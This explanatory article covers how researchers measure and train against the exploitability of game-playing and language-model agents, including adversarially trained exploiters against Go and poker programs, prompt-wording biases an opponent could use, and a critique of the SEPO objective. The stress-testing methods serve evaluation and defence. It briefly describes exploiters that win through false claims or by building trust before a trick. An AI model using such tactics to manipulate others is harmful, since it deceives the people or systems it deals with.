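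In 2024, Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences: training the program on hand-made examples of the attack, alternating between training new adversaries and training the program against them, and changing the type of neural network. Some stopped the known attacks, but none held up against newly trained adversaries, which mostly found new forms of the same ring attack. Testing only with the old adversaries would have made some of the defences look successful.

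### Fixed opponents and win rates

A fixed pool of opponents has the same limitation as those old adversaries, because its members weren't fitted to the current target. The target's largest loss to any member of the pool is still a valid lower bound on its exploitability, as with the 43 bots in repeated rock-paper-scissors.

Win rates against other models reveal even less, since those models are usually trying to play well in general. Dewey and colleagues tested Solly in a two-player game against opponents of several kinds:

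| Opponent | Hands | Solly's win rate | Solly's winnings per 100 hands | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1,000 | 60% | 19 | 3 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1,000 | 55% | 9 | 3 |
| Expert human players | 100 | 48% | −4 | 10 |
| Trained exploiter | 1,000 | 44% | −12 | 3 |

The first two rows suggest a strong player, and the third is consistent with an even match. Only the last row shows that an opponent could reliably win money from Solly.

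An average win rate can also hide a severe weakness against one opponent. A model that wins 60% of its games against each of nine opponents and loses every game to a tenth has an average win rate of 54% across the ten.

### What language adds

An exploiter that writes text has far more possible moves to search than one that chooses bids. Gemma 4 has a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens, which allows about $10^{108}$ messages of 20 tokens. Most are nonsense, and many of the rest share a meaning, but a tester can't safely treat messages with the same meaning as one move because wording alone can change a model's choice. In Foster's experiment, Nemotron, answering without reasoning, chose an action 48 percentage points more often when it was labeled Z than when it was labeled W. An opponent in a conversation can choose its wording, so it could exploit biases like this without having a better strategy.

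Changing the target model's prompt can change its policy even if the weights stay the same, so an exploitability figure applies to a model with a particular prompt and settings.

Measured exploitability also depends on how the tester handles unreadable outputs. Suppose a model breaks even whenever a program can read its move, but writes something unreadable in 10% of games. If a win is worth 1 point and a loss −1, counting those games as losses gives the opponent an average gain of 0.1 points per game. Replaying them instead removes that gain.

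Neither resampling invalid replies nor counting them as failures is always right. Foster sampled a new reply when one was invalid. Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, counted unreadable answers as failures. One of their trained models failed all of its largest test games because it produced no readable answers, so its score in those games didn't measure its strategy. A third approach forces the model to choose among the valid actions. This always produces a move, but it may not reflect what the model would do in use.

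Long conversations also increase the compute needed to train and test an exploiter. The exploiter may have to gain the target's trust over several messages before a trick works, and it receives no reward until the end. In testing, if games end in a win or a loss, an edge of 0.05 points per game reaches two standard errors only after about 1,600 games. At 10,000 tokens per game, testing one exploiter against one version of the target takes 16 million tokens.

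These costs affect the published results. To limit fees, Foster took only 10 replies per wording from commercial models, compared with 40 from models run on local hardware, so the intervals for the commercial models are generally wider. Sarkar and colleagues trained new exploiters for every round of their Among Us training, but with a small model and very short messages.

### Exploitability as a reward

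When a program can calculate exploitability, a trainer can use it as a reward. Nie and colleagues did this with two-player zero-sum games that consist of a single table of payoffs. The model reads the table $A$ and writes down a full strategy for each player, $\mathbf p$ for the rows and $\mathbf q$ for the columns. Since it states the probabilities itself, nobody has to estimate them from repeated moves. The reward is

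$$r=1-\frac{\max_i(A\mathbf q)_i-\min_j(\mathbf p^{\top}A)_j}{2(\max A-\min A)}.$$

The numerator is the most the row player could earn against $\mathbf q$, minus the least the row player could earn by playing $\mathbf p$. The fraction is the usual exploitability divided by the range of payoffs.

In ordinary matching pennies, the row player wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. Suppose the model proposes playing heads 75% of the time for the row player ($\mathbf p$) and 50% for the column player ($\mathbf q$). The row player can't gain anything against $\mathbf q$, but the column player can limit $\mathbf p$ to an average payoff of −0.5 by always playing tails. The reward is $1-0.5/4=0.875$. Any equilibrium earns 1, and the trainer never has to reveal one.

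The numerator can't exceed the range of payoffs, so the fraction is at most 0.5. Nie and colleagues count an answer as a success if the fraction is below 0.10, which is a fifth of that maximum.

Qwen3.5-9B was trained on tables with two or three actions per player and tested on larger ones. With the best of four answers counted for each game, the untrained model solved 2% of the five-action games. After training with this reward, it solved 37% on average, but the three runs ranged from 14% to 58%. A model trained to imitate a solver's answers averaged 61%. With only the first answer counted, the averages were 21% for the reward-trained model and 33% for the imitation-trained one.

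In theory, the reward has an advantage over imitation, because if no payoff in the table changes by more than $d$, the exploitability of a fixed answer changes by at most $2d$, whereas the equilibrium a solver chooses can change a lot after a tiny change in the payoffs. In practice, the reward-trained models weren't reliably better on unfamiliar kinds of payoffs. On games with eight actions and normally distributed payoffs, they solved 36% on average, compared with 49% for the imitation models, and their results differed widely between runs.

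### Why merging both roles cancels the gradient

The model learns nothing from a more obvious reward, the points each answer wins, if the trainer scores the same text as both the row player's and the column player's answer and puts both scores in one GRPO group.

Suppose two answers earn 0.6 and 0.2 as the row player. In a zero-sum game they earn −0.6 and −0.2 as the column player. The mean of the four scores is zero and their standard deviation is about 0.45. The first answer therefore gets an advantage of 1.34 in one role and −1.34 in the other. Since the text is the same in both roles, the two updates cancel:

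$$\frac{r}{\sigma}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)+\frac{-r}{\sigma}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)=0$$

Nie and colleagues prove that this happens in every batch, not just on average. Any penalty for drifting from the starting model remains, but it carries no information about the game. Self-play as in SPIRAL avoids the problem because each player writes its own text. The exploitability reward avoids it because it adds up what each player could gain by changing strategy, and neither amount can be negative.

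### SEPO and its opponent pools

Exact exploitability isn't available in most language games, so Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda (2026), in *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies*, tried to train with an estimate from a fixed pool. Their objective, SEPO, is

$$J=u-\lambda_e e-\lambda_c c-\lambda_x x.$$

Here $u$ is the model's own payoff, $e$ is what hostile opponents gain from the model, $c$ measures harmful collusion, and $x$ measures bad outcomes such as failed deals. The $\lambda$ values weight the penalties. Each of the first three terms comes from play against a separate pool of simple programs. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, the training pool includes tit-for-tat, the exploit pool has a program that always defects and one that alternates, and the collusion pool has a program that always cooperates.

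The paper warns that putting one program in several pools would create conflicting training signals, but its list assigns some programs to more than one pool in three of the five games. In Kuhn poker, for example, an approximate equilibrium player is in both the training pool and the exploit pool.

The only other program in the poker exploit pool always bets. Arumugam and colleagues report that both of their models reached zero exploitability in this game, but this shows only that the pool's two programs gained nothing against them. A player who always calls a bet when holding the queen does well against an opponent who always bets. That player loses extra chips to an opponent who bets only with the king, but the pool doesn't include one. Gemma 4 had already reached zero after imitation, before SEPO training began. Qwen 3.5-4B reached zero at step 75 but ended at 0.847, worse than its starting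 score of 0.705.

### Does SEPO's penalty survive?

In the printed algorithm, SEPO's penalties have no effect on the update. The algorithm calculates one total penalty $P$ for each training opponent and subtracts it from every rollout's payoff $u_{t,r}$ in round $t$. It then subtracts the average over the rollouts:

$$(u_{t,r}-P)-(\bar u_t-P)=u_{t,r}-\bar u_t$$

If two rollouts earn 5 and 3 in a round and the penalty is 2, their rewards become 3 and 1. Subtracting the mean gives 1 and −1 with or without the penalty. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't restore the penalty's effect, because subtracting a constant from both rewards leaves their standard deviation unchanged.

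Arumugam and colleagues recognise that a constant penalty cancels out, and write that SEPO avoids this by normalising each round separately and by computing the exploit penalty for each rollout against freshly sampled opponents. Normalising by round doesn't work, because the penalty is also the same for all rollouts within a round. Computing a separate penalty for each rollout contradicts the algorithm printed in the paper, though the team's code may differ.

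Even giving each rollout its own penalty wouldn't be enough if the penalty came from a separate game. All the rollouts come from the same weights, so differences in the penalty would reflect luck in those games, not the moves that the update reinforces. The penalties would add noise to the update without changing its average direction. The trainer could instead apply the penalty to the moves the model made against the hostile opponents.

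The results don't show whether the penalties helped, because the tables compare SEPO with the untrained and imitation models but not with a model trained on payoff alone. Some scores improved a lot. In a negotiation over several items, Gemma 4's exploit score rose from 0.06 to 6.03 after imitation and fell to 0.14 after SEPO. Training on payoff alone might have produced the same drop, since a model that concedes too much can raise its payoff by conceding less.

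### When an opponent's gain is not a loss

An exploiter's gain equals the target's loss in a zero-sum game, but not necessarily in a mixed-motive game. In the version of matching pennies shown earlier, suppose a model plays Column and always chooses Left. Row can choose Top and earn $80 instead of its equilibrium average of $18.75, a gain of $61.25. The model gets $10 instead of $15, so it loses only $5. Nemotron, playing Column, nearly always chose whichever action came first in the prompt, and gains like Row's, much larger than the target's loss, account for much of its 56.2% score.

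The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows why neither of two obvious measures works. These are the approximate average payoffs per round in a long game, with 3 points each for mutual cooperation:

| Target policy | With its own copy | Selfish best responder earns | Target earns against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Always defect | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tit-for-tat | 3 | 3 | 3 |

One measure is how much a player can gain by switching to a best response when a policy plays against a copy of itself. This gain is 2 for the policy that always cooperates and 0 for the other two, so it doesn't distinguish a bad equilibrium from a good one. The other measure is how much the opponent earns above the cooperative payoff. Permanent defection gets the best score on this measure, $1-3=-2$.

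SEPO defines exploitability in two inconsistent ways. Its formula subtracts the fair payoff from the opponent's payoff, so exploitability in the prisoner's dilemma can't exceed $5-3=2$. Elsewhere, the paper describes the measure as the opponent's payoff minus the model's, which can reach 5. The paper reports 5.000 for the untrained Qwen model, which matches only the second definition.

A tit-for-tat player loses the first of eight rounds to a constant defector by 5 points and draws the rest, so its exploit score under that second definition is $5/8=0.625$. The paper's text reports the same score for Gemma 4 at every stage, although one table gives values between 0.703 and 0.828. A model that always defects would score 0 against the same opponent and look safer. SEPO's other terms are supposed to compensate for this, but they can't if they cancel.

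The exploiter's goal also matters, so a full test requires both a selfish exploiter and a hostile one. A selfish exploiter may get its highest payoff by cooperating, as happened against the models that Piche and colleagues trained with Advantage Alignment. A hostile exploiter, rewarded for lowering the target's payoff, could still hurt tit-for-tat by defecting throughout, though this would also lower its own payoff.

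### What a credible report should state

A reader can interpret an exploitability figure only with some details of the test:

- The target's weights, prompt, temperature and tools, and whether it could reason before acting. Anthony and colleagues found their agents more exploitable at low temperatures, where they play more predictably.
- The exploiter's starting model, training method, number of games and access to the target. The report should also show whether its winnings were still rising when training stopped.
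- The results of several exploiters, including failed runs, with the final scores measured in new games. Choosing the best exploiter and scoring it on the same games overstates the gain.
- A test on a target with a known weakness. If an exploiter can't find that weakness, its failure against a stronger target means little. The early version of Solly served this purpose in Liar's Poker.
- The measure (exploitability or NashConv, for example), its units and the equilibrium payoff, if anyone knows it.
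- The number of unreadable outputs on each side and how they affected the score.
- Both players' payoffs in a mixed-motive game, against a selfish exploiter and against a cooperative partner.

Sample conversations help too, because they show whether the exploiter won through strategy, false claims or a fault in the program that reads the moves. If no exploiter succeeds, researchers can report only that these exploiters found no weakness with this budget and access, not that the model is unexploitable.
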